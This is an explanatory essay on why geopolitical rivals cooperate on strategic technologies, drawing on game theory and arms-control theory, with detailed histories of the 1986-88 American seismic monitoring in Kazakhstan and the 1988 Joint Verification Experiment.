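# Why geopolitical rivals cooperate on strategic technologies, from Cold War nuclear verification to present-day AI research

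## Why rivals would cooperate at all, and what holds them back

A strategic technology is one that states believe affects their military or economic power over rivals. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way. States competing for the lead in such a technology spend heavily on it, keep their results secret and try to deny the other side what it needs. Yet rivals have sometimes worked together on these technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The puzzle is why a state would help a competitor with a technology in which it wants to lead.

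Scholars differ in how they use the terms coordination, collaboration and cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines coordination as several parties acknowledging a shared view, or agreeing on a common goal and then pursuing it separately. Collaboration means pursuing the goal jointly, and cooperation covers both. The paper's example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent about how to develop and use AI, without starting any joint work. The American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes collaborated when they tested AI models together. The distinction matters a good deal between rivals because states can coordinate without letting anyone into a laboratory, while collaboration usually requires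 them to show the other side something.

### Reasons to cooperate

Some dangers cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. Criminals who launder money through cryptocurrency can move their business to whichever country monitors them least, and the United States and China have agreed to combat this together. Rivals can reduce other dangers only if both act. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. If only one had agreed, an error by the other's machines could still have endangered both countries.

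A state in the lead may also share technology with a rival because doing so makes the leading state itself safer. Bucknall and colleagues cite the American designs for locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation, which the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Rivals may also want to reduce misunderstandings, which was the purpose of the unarmed surveillance flights under the Open Skies Treaty. They may also want to share the cost of projects that neither wants to fund alone, such as the International Space Station and the experimental fusion reactor ITER.

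These motives are plausible, and the cases illustrating them come from the literature on AI cooperation. A case can fit a motive without having been caused by it, and a government may sign an agreement for several reasons at once. The amount of contact required also varies widely with the motive. The nuclear promise of 2024 required no access to anything, whereas a space station takes years of shared engineering.

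Academics and companies have their own reasons to cooperate, which may have nothing to do with the rivalry between their governments. A researcher may want to work with a colleague abroad because that colleague knows the subject best. A company may depend on a firm in the rival country for one step of its supply chain, or may have to make its products compatible with local ones to keep selling there. These contacts can therefore continue even when the governments barely talk.

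### The prisoner's dilemma

Rivals have many reasons to cooperate, but they do so less often than those reasons would suggest. Much of the explanation lies in a game that two scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invented around 1950. Robert Axelrod describes it with dollar payoffs in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets $3. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing.

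In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns $5 instead of $3 against a cooperator, and $1 instead of nothing against a defector. So two sensible players both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating. Two states deciding whether to build a weapon can face the same problem. Both would be better off if neither built it than if both did, but each would do best by building it while the other held back.

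The way out is to play more than once. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the game repeatedly against one another. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperated on the first move and then copied the other player's previous move. Many more people entered a second tournament, knowing how the first had ended, and Tit for Tat won again. It never outscores the opponent it is playing, but it does well overall because it gets others to cooperate and answers a defection at once.

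Repetition encourages cooperation only if the end is uncertain. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The next meeting also has to matter enough, a condition Axelrod describes as a long "shadow" of the future. The players do not need to trust or like each other. On the western front in the First World War, soldiers who faced the same enemy unit for months often left its ration wagons alone because the enemy could shell their own wagons in return.

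The payoffs above show how likely another round must be to deter cheating. Suppose a player cheats, and the partner notices and defects from then on. The cheater gains $2 in the first round ($5 instead of $3) and loses $2 in every later one ($1 instead of $3), so cheating stops being profitable once each round has at least an even chance of leading to another. If the partner takes four rounds to notice, the cheater gains the extra $2 four times before the losses begin, and the chance of another round must be about 84% to deter cheating. Axelrod concluded that arms control agreements can last only if each side detects violations before they add up to an advantage that retaliation can no longer cancel.

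The game assumes that players care only about their own winnings and can eventually see what the other did. These simplifications may not hold for rivals in technology.

### Relative gains

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco disputed the idea that states care only about their own gains. States have no higher authority to protect them, and a partner that grows stronger today may be an enemy later. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reports the central claim that, whatever the issue, states aim above all to stop others from growing stronger relative to them. On this view, a state should turn down a deal that would bring it a large gain if it expects its partner to gain more. The Open University gives the example of China and the United States, either of which might give up economic growth for fear of what the other would do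 with its share.

Grieco also put the idea into a formula. If a state's own payoff is V and its partner's is W, the deal is worth

U = V − k(W − V)

to the state, where k measures how much it minds the gap. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies. Lieshout tried the formula on an example and found that it allows more cooperation than the verbal claim does. Let the state gain 25 and its partner 60, a gap of 35. With k at 0.7 the deal is worth 25 − 24.5 = 0.5, so the state accepts, although the partner gets more than twice as much. At 0.8 the same deal is worth −3 and the state refuses. Everything then turns on the size of k, which the theory leaves open.

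Lieshout also objects that a state may loathe an ally's larger gain from an alliance but join anyway, because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The same reasoning applies to technologies whose failure could ruin both sides, where having no deal may be far worse than accepting a lopsided one and falling a little behind.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) focused on the situation states face, whereas earlier writers had mostly traced the debate over cooperation to different assumptions about states' preferences. In Powell's model, states want only to do well for themselves, but a rival's larger gain worries them when the rival could use it to attack them successfully. If war would be too damaging to be worth starting, unequal gains do little harm and cooperation becomes possible. The number of competitors also matters, because refusing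 a deal keeps a single rival from pulling ahead, but when there are many competitors, a state that refuses falls behind all those that accept. Concern about relative gains should therefore be strongest between two leading states that could realistically go to war, which roughly describes the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and perhaps the United States and China now.

### Transparency and security

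Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the fear of undetected cheating is not enough to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, because a state can usually prove that it is keeping its word by letting the other side inspect. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of its output, so the savings from limiting weapons ought to be worth the intrusion.

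Coe and Vaynman answer that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets a rival can exploit. Someone who checks that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, also learns things that would help in attacking the base. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

The argument uses a model with two states, one that might arm and one that watches. They bargain over a disputed issue in repeated rounds. In each round, the watcher either offers a settlement or takes a costly step, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest secretly in weapons. Investing is costly and may fail, but success would force the watcher to make better offers from then on. Before the next round, the watcher receives a signal about whether the other state invested. The signal never falsely indicates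 an investment, but it can miss one, which is less likely if monitors have been admitted.

A deal means more generous offers in return for restraint. Leaving out a small discount for the wait until the next round, secret cheating does not pay if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − c

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within the round, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves for the two rivals together, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward. G is what a cheat would gain from the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and c is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, since a successful build-up becomes known anyway. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

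The inequality gives the minimum level of monitoring, τ, that is sufficient. More monitoring is needed when a state could arm quickly or when the new weapons would make a large difference. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a country that already has a hundred.

Inspection also has a ceiling, above which the watching state would learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build weapons designed around what it had learned, than to keep the deal. The two states can settle on any level of inspection between the floor and the ceiling, but if the floor is above the ceiling, no deal is possible, even though both would gain from one. Where satellites and spies already provide enough monitoring, states can avoid this problem by making what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which involves no inspectors.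 If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and watch each other, and the main results still hold.

The gap between the inspection needed to detect cheating and the inspection a state can accept depends on the technology and the country. Small things that a state can make quickly, at many sites, or that look like civilian goods need closer inspection. Plants that produce the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without going everywhere. But turning that material into a bomb is a small job that many military bases could do under the cover of ordinary explosives tests. Coe and Vaynman draw the same contrast between warships and cyber weapons.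 Inspections are riskiest for a state when the limited item sits next to other secrets, and when its government is already secretive.

Between the world wars, the same governments agreed to limit large warships but reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Large warships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the naval treaties contained no inspections. With armies and air forces, only close inspection would have shown who was cheating, partly because civil aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. The Allies had shown that such inspection was feasible when they supervised German disarmament after 1919. But the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers worried that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it if it learned of the shortages.

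Coe and Vaynman compare two pairs of Cold War negotiations. Talks in 1964 on freezing the number of strategic missiles failed, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded some years later, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. The second pair concerned intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to American stealth and radar work. The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a treaty. This time the Americans asked for access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing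 the design of the others. The comparison strongly supports the theory, but it is not a controlled experiment, because the Soviet Union also got a new leader in 1985, and its political leadership came to suspect that the generals who opposed inspections were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

The trade-off can lead a state to obstruct inspectors even when it has little left to hide, as happened in Iraq. Iraq went on obstructing them even though it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, intending to resume them once sanctions ended. The inspectors most needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that had concealed the programmes, but that service also guarded Saddam's life. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took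 the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the invasion followed in 2003.

Together, these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody has shown how much of that money better inspection would have saved.

Coe and Vaynman see a few ways to ease the trade-off. An outside body could carry out inspections and report only whether a state complies, if both sides trust it to be impartial and to keep spies off its teams. Better sensors could let rivals check more from a distance. Open societies are also easier to monitor without their permission.

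Their theory concerns treaties that limit weapons, but joint research raises a similar difficulty. Scientists who work together have to share some information, and they may reveal more than the work requires. For research on AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues worry about exposed secrets too, as well as dangerous progress in AI generally, special help to the rival, and opportunities for sabotage.

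### An illustration in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how the obstacles can outweigh the benefits. Suppose a disaster with some technology would do a state 100 units of harm, and a joint project with its rival would cut the chance of that disaster by 5 percentage points. The project would then prevent 5 units of expected harm. But it would also do the state 2 units of harm by helping the rival catch up, and another 2 by exposing some secrets. That leaves a net benefit of 1, so the state should cooperate. If exposing the secrets did 4 units of harm instead, the state would lose 1 overall and should stay out, even though the danger and the project's effect on it would be unchanged.

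The gain of 5 assumes that the rival does its part, which is where the prisoner's dilemma comes in. If the rival is only 70% likely to do so, and the state bears its costs either way, the expected gain drops to 3.5, which is less than even the lower costs of 4. The rival must make the same calculation with its own numbers, and the project goes ahead only if both states expect a net gain.

Each number can change. Secrets are easier to protect when equipment shows an inspector only a yes or no answer to an agreed question. Joint work does less to help a rival catch up if the two sides choose a subject the rival already understands. The project is worth more when the shared danger is more serious, and each side has a better reason to do its part if they expect to deal with each other for decades.

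## American seismologists near the Soviet test site, 1986–1988

In the summer of 1986, American seismologists set up instruments around the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They worked for a private environmental group, not their government. Washington and Moscow had been arguing for years over whether the Soviet Union was keeping to a limit on its nuclear tests, and whether outsiders could tell.

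The limit came from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It allowed underground nuclear tests only up to a yield (the energy an explosion releases) of 150 kilotons of TNT, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1963 treaty already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The secretary of defense then insisted on at least 150, probably because that limit would hardly affect the American weapons programme. The treaty took effect only in 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger warheads first. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments also agreed to tolerate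 one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, although both governments said they were observing it. President Jimmy Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted to ban all nuclear tests instead. Ronald Reagan opposed any further limits, and his administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The delay made these accusations harder to settle. Once the treaty was in force, the two sides were to exchange the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area, so that each could check its estimates of the other's tests. Because the treaty was unratified, they did not do so until June 1988.

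### Estimating a yield from abroad

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The first to arrive is the P wave, which travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air, and seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record it. Seismologists turn the recording into a magnitude:

mb = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds of the wave, in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and C makes up for the weakening of the wave with distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so one extra unit of magnitude means a wave ten times as large. After averaging the results from many stations, seismologists find the yield Y from a second formula:

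magnitude = a + b log Y + bias correction

The constants a and b have to come from explosions of known yield. The American government used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and it kept its values for the constants secret.

The bias correction is needed because the upper mantle, the layer just below the Earth's crust, is unusually hot under Nevada and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The mantle under Kazakhstan is cold and absorbs less, so a Soviet explosion there looks larger from a distance than one of the same yield in Nevada. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

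The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, examined the problem in 1988. Some seismic waves travel near the surface and largely avoid the hot rock. Measured against these, P-wave magnitudes from the Soviet and American sites differed by 0.3 to 0.4 units, and calculations that the Office printed used a correction of 0.35. Its effect on the yield depends on b. The Office did publish a formula for one of the near-surface waves, the Lg wave, in which the slope works out at about 0.76 near 150 kilotons, so 0.75 is a reasonable stand-in for the secret P-wave value. Leaving out the correction then multiplies the estimated yield by

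10^(0.35/0.75) ≈ 2.9

A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like a test of about 440 kilotons. With the same slope, the LONGSHOT error corresponds to a bias of 0.43, slightly above the Office's range.

As soon as the two sides began observing the treaty in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests started reporting yields well over the limit, and the Carter administration complained privately to Moscow. The centre's scientific advisers agreed in 1977 that its yield estimates needed a bias correction. But they did not want to risk underestimating Soviet tests, and van der Vink and Paine report that they recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. With the figures above, half the correction would still make a 150-kiloton test appear to be about 257 kilotons. The government raised the correction several times over the following decade but kept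 accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

Single estimates also scatter at random. American officials put this uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit. If the errors are independent, two such tests would both appear to be within it only about once in 1,600 tries, so a country would be unlikely to hide a series of them.

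A mistake in the bias correction is more serious because it shifts every yield estimate for a site in the same direction, so averaging the estimates does not remove it. Seismologists can fix it through calibration, by recording explosions of known yield at the site.

Seismologists can reduce the random error by measuring several kinds of wave. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√n), so three methods that each have a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5. But explosions below about 50 kilotons often produce additional waves too weak to reach stations outside the country, which is one reason to want instruments inside it.

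A complete ban on testing raised the further problem of small, hidden tests. A cheat could muffle a bomb by setting it off in an underground cavity so large that the blast would not permanently deform the rock. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this makes low-frequency seismic waves about 70 times weaker. The cavity for a 5-kiloton test in salt would have to be at least 86 metres across, and digging it unnoticed would be difficult. Muffling is also far less effective at high frequencies. For a 1-kiloton explosion, it makes waves of 20 cycles per second only about seven times weaker. Seismologists who wanted to show that a ban was enforceable therefore needed high-frequency instruments fairly close to the test site.

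### How the stations came to Kazakhstan

On 6 August 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and its officials suggested that the Soviet Union might be carrying out small tests in secret. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, the American physicist Frank von Hippel met Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev. Velikhov told him that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group put seismometers around the test site, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

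Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019) recall in *Citizen Scientist* that talks on banning underground tests had failed in 1962 because President Kennedy wanted at least five or six inspections a year on Soviet soil and Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. In 1979, however, Moscow accepted a US proposal for an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk. Washington then withdrew the offer because the equipment fell under export controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

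Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, developed a similar plan while working on a different problem. He recalls in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) that he was trying to count secret American tests when he realised that seismometers outside the Nevada site could detect them. He thought nobody would fund a project that monitored only the United States, and a colleague suggested monitoring both countries. In January 1986, Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev asking for permission. A Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on the United States to stop testing, and Cochran abandoned them. He then got himself invited to a meeting of American and Soviet scientists in Virginia, where he presented the idea and talked to von Hippel.

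Three organisations went to Moscow in May 1986 as candidates to monitor the test sites. An international association of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey participate. That left NRDC, whose chairman signed an agreement with Velikhov on 28 May to place three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. American foundations soon gave $1 million, and NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million.

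The seismologists, from three American universities, set up their first station on 9 July (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). Velikhov later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had consulted the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, only after the project was under way. Hardliners there objected strongly, and when Gorbachev suggested calling it off, Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Velikhov is the only source for this story. According to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, Velikhov had sought government approval before signing, so the project perhaps surprised the leadership less than his story suggests.

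The Soviet authorities let the Americans choose places 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site and gave them geological data, but kept them off the site. These details come from Amramina and Pilipenko's (2018) Russian history of the project, which draws on interviews with participants. In July 1986, Moscow had not decided whether the Americans could record Soviet nuclear tests after the moratorium ended. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the Soviets perhaps did not want precise measurements of their explosions.

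Even so, the stations were much less intrusive than other methods of measurement would have been. A distant seismometer shows when and where an explosion took place and roughly how large it was. Analysing the nuclear debris is the most accurate way to find a yield, but it requires access to the test site and can reveal how the weapon was built. Seismic monitoring therefore had an advantage under the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because it could show whether a country was testing without exposing much else.

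The United States was stricter with its visitors. When a Soviet team came in November 1986 to choose sites for the stations around the Nevada test site, the State Department barred it from Nevada. NRDC reported that the administration would admit the team if it watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred method, which measured yields at the test site itself. The Soviets answered that a group of seismologists was not the right delegation for that, and chose the sites using material their American colleagues supplied. But NRDC's chairman had contacts in the administration who helped the project get permission to ship seismometers to the Soviet Union and to build stations on federal land.

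In September 1987, the two teams set off three chemical explosions in Kazakhstan, of 10 or 20 tons each, to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. An instrument 255 kilometres away clearly recorded one of the 10-ton explosions, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time. The stations in the United States began operating in early 1988, and Soviet seismologists could finally visit Nevada. On 29 April, 10 tons of TNT exploded under the Black Rock Desert there. The Black Rock Desert Wiki has a page on the explosion, *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*.

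The project also helped Soviet seismology catch up. In an internal 1986 report, the Soviet institute involved admitted that American instruments were clearly ahead in technology and readiness for use. The institute improved its own digital recording system for the project and installed it beside the American equipment at one station.

### Detection and compliance

By 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment had found that stations outside the Soviet Union were enough to monitor a test limit of about 10 kilotons. Most experts agreed that a good network inside the country could lower that limit to around 5 kilotons, if a treaty also set strict rules on activities such as large mining explosions. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, seismologists did not agree that even an internal network could identify every hidden test.

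The recordings from Kazakhstan impressed the Office. They suggested that a muffled test of about 3 kilotons would still produce large high-frequency signals, at least where the rock carries seismic waves well. But seismologists disagreed about how far results from near one test site applied to the rest of the Soviet Union.

The Office concluded that the evidence was consistent with Soviet observance of the treaty. It printed calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. The yields estimated from P waves alone ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Adding surface waves, where available, lowered the average to 150 and the highest yield to 161. With a smaller bias correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests came out above the limit, but the same method put roughly as many American tests above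 it. If a country tests right at the limit, about half of those tests should measure slightly over it.

This conclusion depends heavily on the bias correction. If the true bias were 0.25 instead of 0.35, a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons would actually have yielded about 204. The evidence for the correction was good but mostly indirect in 1988. Sykes and colleagues had chosen 0.35 because it made the yields calculated from P waves agree with those from surface waves, so the two sets of yields were not independent checks on each other.

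The Office also had an argument that did not depend on geology. The Soviet Union had agreed to let American experts measure explosions at its test site. A government that had been cheating would have had good reason to refuse, because better calibration would improve the estimates for old tests as well as new ones.

In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Seismologists had Norwegian recordings of Lg waves from four of them, and van der Vink and Paine found that yields estimated from these recordings matched the published figures to within about 30%. This check relies on Soviet figures, but its result agreed with the other checks. In February 1990, the administration of George H. W. Bush stopped calling the violations "likely" and wrote only that past evidence had suggested some.

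### What the scientists changed

The project's clearest effect was to change where foreign instruments could be placed. In a 1988 debate with Barker, published in *Nuclear Testing*, Cochran said that the Soviet Union had never before let American scientists monitor any kind of arms control on its territory. In 1987, members of Congress had proposed that the Geological Survey take over the work and install 12 stations. Moscow seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan, while a Pentagon official complained that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet explosions.

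In April 1988, the Survey joined a consortium of American universities in a seismic programme with the Soviet Academy, and by 1993 the partners were planning about 20 stations across the former Soviet Union. According to van der Vink and Paine, the consortium had approached the Academy after seeing that the Soviet Union would now accept such stations. In this case, private scientists made it possible for a government agency to follow them when it had been unable to go first.

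The seismologists' influence on testing itself is harder to establish. Von Hippel and Kurokawa say the project had a huge impact on Congress. In August 1986, a month after the seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest American tests. It had never passed a binding moratorium before, and NRDC reported that several important moderates saw the stations as a sign of a new Soviet attitude. But negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. The United States continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

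In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues more broadly that international networks of scientists and doctors advanced arms control on the Soviet side from Khrushchev's time to Gorbachev's. Many observers think these networks had negligible influence and that the Reagan administration alone deserves credit for ending the Cold War. The seismic project fits Evangelista's account in some ways, since the American plan, staff and money all came from outside the government. But the fullest accounts of its influence come from people who took part, and the project was hardly private on the Soviet side. Gorbachev listened to Velikhov, and he had stopped testing months before Cochran drafted his letters.

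Reagan invited Soviet experts to watch a yield measurement in Nevada in April 1986, a month before NRDC signed its agreement, and that proposal led to the official joint measurements of 1988. The NRDC project therefore cannot have been the source of the idea, though it may have made the proposal easier for Moscow to accept.

The seismologists Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed said that specialists in both countries already knew most of the project's results, including the difference between the rocks of Nevada and Kazakhstan. In their view, the project mattered because it showed politicians and the public what seismology could already do, which made it harder to use technical uncertainty as an excuse.

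Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that verification was never the main obstacle to a test ban. They say officials who wanted to continue testing exaggerated the uncertainties to delay it. Neither author was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the 1988 study for Congress and Paine worked for NRDC. But Barker's case for testing gives their argument some support, because it did not depend on verification. In his debate with Cochran, he said the United States had to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons, because new missiles and bombers needed new warheads.

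In October 1992, Congress forced a halt to American tests with a law that suspended them for nine months and would end them after 1996 unless another country was still testing. When the law passed, the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia had not tested for two years, so Congress had reasons to act that had little to do with seismology.

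## The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

In August and September 1988, the American and Soviet governments went much further than the private seismologists had. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while a team from the other country measured the yield, using cables that ran within about ten metres of the bomb. The experiment was meant to settle how to check the 150-kiloton limit set by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the US Senate had still not approved after 14 years, and by a 1976 companion treaty on explosions for civil purposes.

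### Negotiating the experiment

The Reagan administration had argued since 1983 that seismometers outside the Soviet Union were too inaccurate and that Americans should measure large Soviet tests on site. The Soviet Union preferred a complete ban, with seismologists checking that both sides complied. Low-level talks that began in the summer of 1986 did not settle the matter. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, reports that in April 1987 the Soviet side suggested experiments at both test sites to compare the methods. The White House later called the experiment an American initiative, which was partly fair, since Reagan had invited Soviet experts to a measurement in Nevada a year before the Soviet suggestion.

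On 17 September 1987, the two governments announced full negotiations, which opened in Geneva that November. They agreed to write new verification protocols for the two old treaties first. Once they had ratified the treaties, they would negotiate further limits on testing, step by step. This order suited Washington, which did not want an early ban, and Moscow got a promise about later talks.

The two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a statement on the experiment on 9 December 1987, during a summit in Washington. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, reported that Soviet officials had resisted the American method because it might let the United States spy on their nuclear secrets, but they now dropped that objection. Each side would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, using the method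 it preferred.

In January 1988, 20 experts from each country visited the other's test site. The Soviet group toured a trailer full of measuring instruments and watched workers bundle cables in a demonstration staged only for the visitors, according to captions in *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, a photograph collection from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. According to the center's *Joint Verification Experiment*, scientists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories had never before had an opportunity to work together.

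Drilling began in March. In April, the US Air Force started loading a 50-tonne drill rig for the flight to Kazakhstan, and in July it loaded another 59 tonnes of measuring equipment. Most of that equipment must have been supporting gear, because *Test ban compliance*, a 1987 article in *Science*, described the method's main electrical unit as the size of a suitcase. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, a local resident asked whether war had begun when a huge American transport aircraft landed near the Soviet test site.

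Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the detailed agreement in Moscow at the end of May. It ran to 105 single-spaced pages with its annex. Each side could put measuring cables in the hole that held the bomb and in a second hole nearby, and could use recordings from five distant seismic stations in each country. In June, each government also gave the other seismic recordings, geological data and yields for five of its past tests.

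The Soviet side had originally proposed a bolder plan in which each country would supply the bomb for the explosion at the other's test site. The visitors would then have known the device's design and could have predicted its yield without relying on either method. Instead, each country used its own bomb, so the visitors had no independent figure. The negotiators agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield, but that reading came from one of the two methods being compared. The experiment could therefore show whether the methods disagreed, but not which one was wrong.

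### How CORRTEX works

Close to an underground nuclear explosion, the shock wave is so strong that solid rock behaves like a fluid. The wave starts out much faster than sound travels in rock and slows down as it spreads. A larger explosion drives a faster wave, so scientists can estimate the yield from the wave's speed. Methods that do this are called hydrodynamic. The American method was CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments), and Soviet scientists had their own versions.

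Drillers make a satellite hole about ten metres from the bomb's hole and slightly deeper, at more than 650 metres for a 150-kiloton test. Technicians lower an electrical cable into it and fill the hole. During the explosion, the shock wave climbs and crushes the cable, making it shorter. A recorder on the surface sends a pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse bounces back from the crushed point, and its travel time gives the length of cable left.

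The rest is geometry. If the cable hangs vertically at a distance d from the explosion, the radius of the shock wave at time t is

R(t) = √(d² + (L₀ − L(t))²)

where L₀ is the length of cable from the surface to the point that the wave crushes first, and L(t) is the length remaining. A formula from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory then connects the radius, in metres, with the yield W, in kilotons, and the time, in milliseconds:

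R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

Solving for the yield gives

W = (R / (6.29 × t^0.475))^5.71

According to the formula, the shock wave is 15.1 metres from the centre one millisecond after a 150-kiloton explosion, and 14.1 metres from it after a 100-kiloton explosion. Because the exponent is large, a 1% error in the distance causes an error of almost 6% in the yield. Surveyors therefore have to know the exact path of both holes, hundreds of metres underground.

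The numbers in the formula are empirical, drawn from past American tests, and they hold only briefly. For a 150-kiloton explosion, the usable period runs from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds, while the wave travels from 11 to 24 metres out. During that time it moves at much the same speed through all the rocks on which the United States had good data, most of them from Nevada. Lamb writes that nobody fully understood why, and that the formula fails in some other rocks. Choosing the period also takes experience. In an example from Van der Vink and Paine, the average estimate for a 62-kiloton test in granite is 110 kilotons over one stretch of the data and 60 over a slightly shorter one.

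American officials often called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement, unlike seismology. Lamb, van der Vink and Paine all reject the distinction, because both methods estimate the yield from the movement of rock, and both give wrong results if the analyst misjudges the rock.

Pound and Kent (1990), in *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithm*, estimated the error for the American arms control agency. Using shock-wave records from 43 American tests, they calculated the value of the formula's first constant that would have given each test's official yield, then measured how much those values varied. They combined this variation with an uncertainty of 18.5 centimetres in the position of the wave. Above 40 kilotons, the error was about 26%, meaning that the true yield had a 95% chance of being no more than 26% above the estimate. The uncertainty in position matters far more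 for small explosions, so the error rose to 33% at 10 kilotons and 57% at 1 kiloton.

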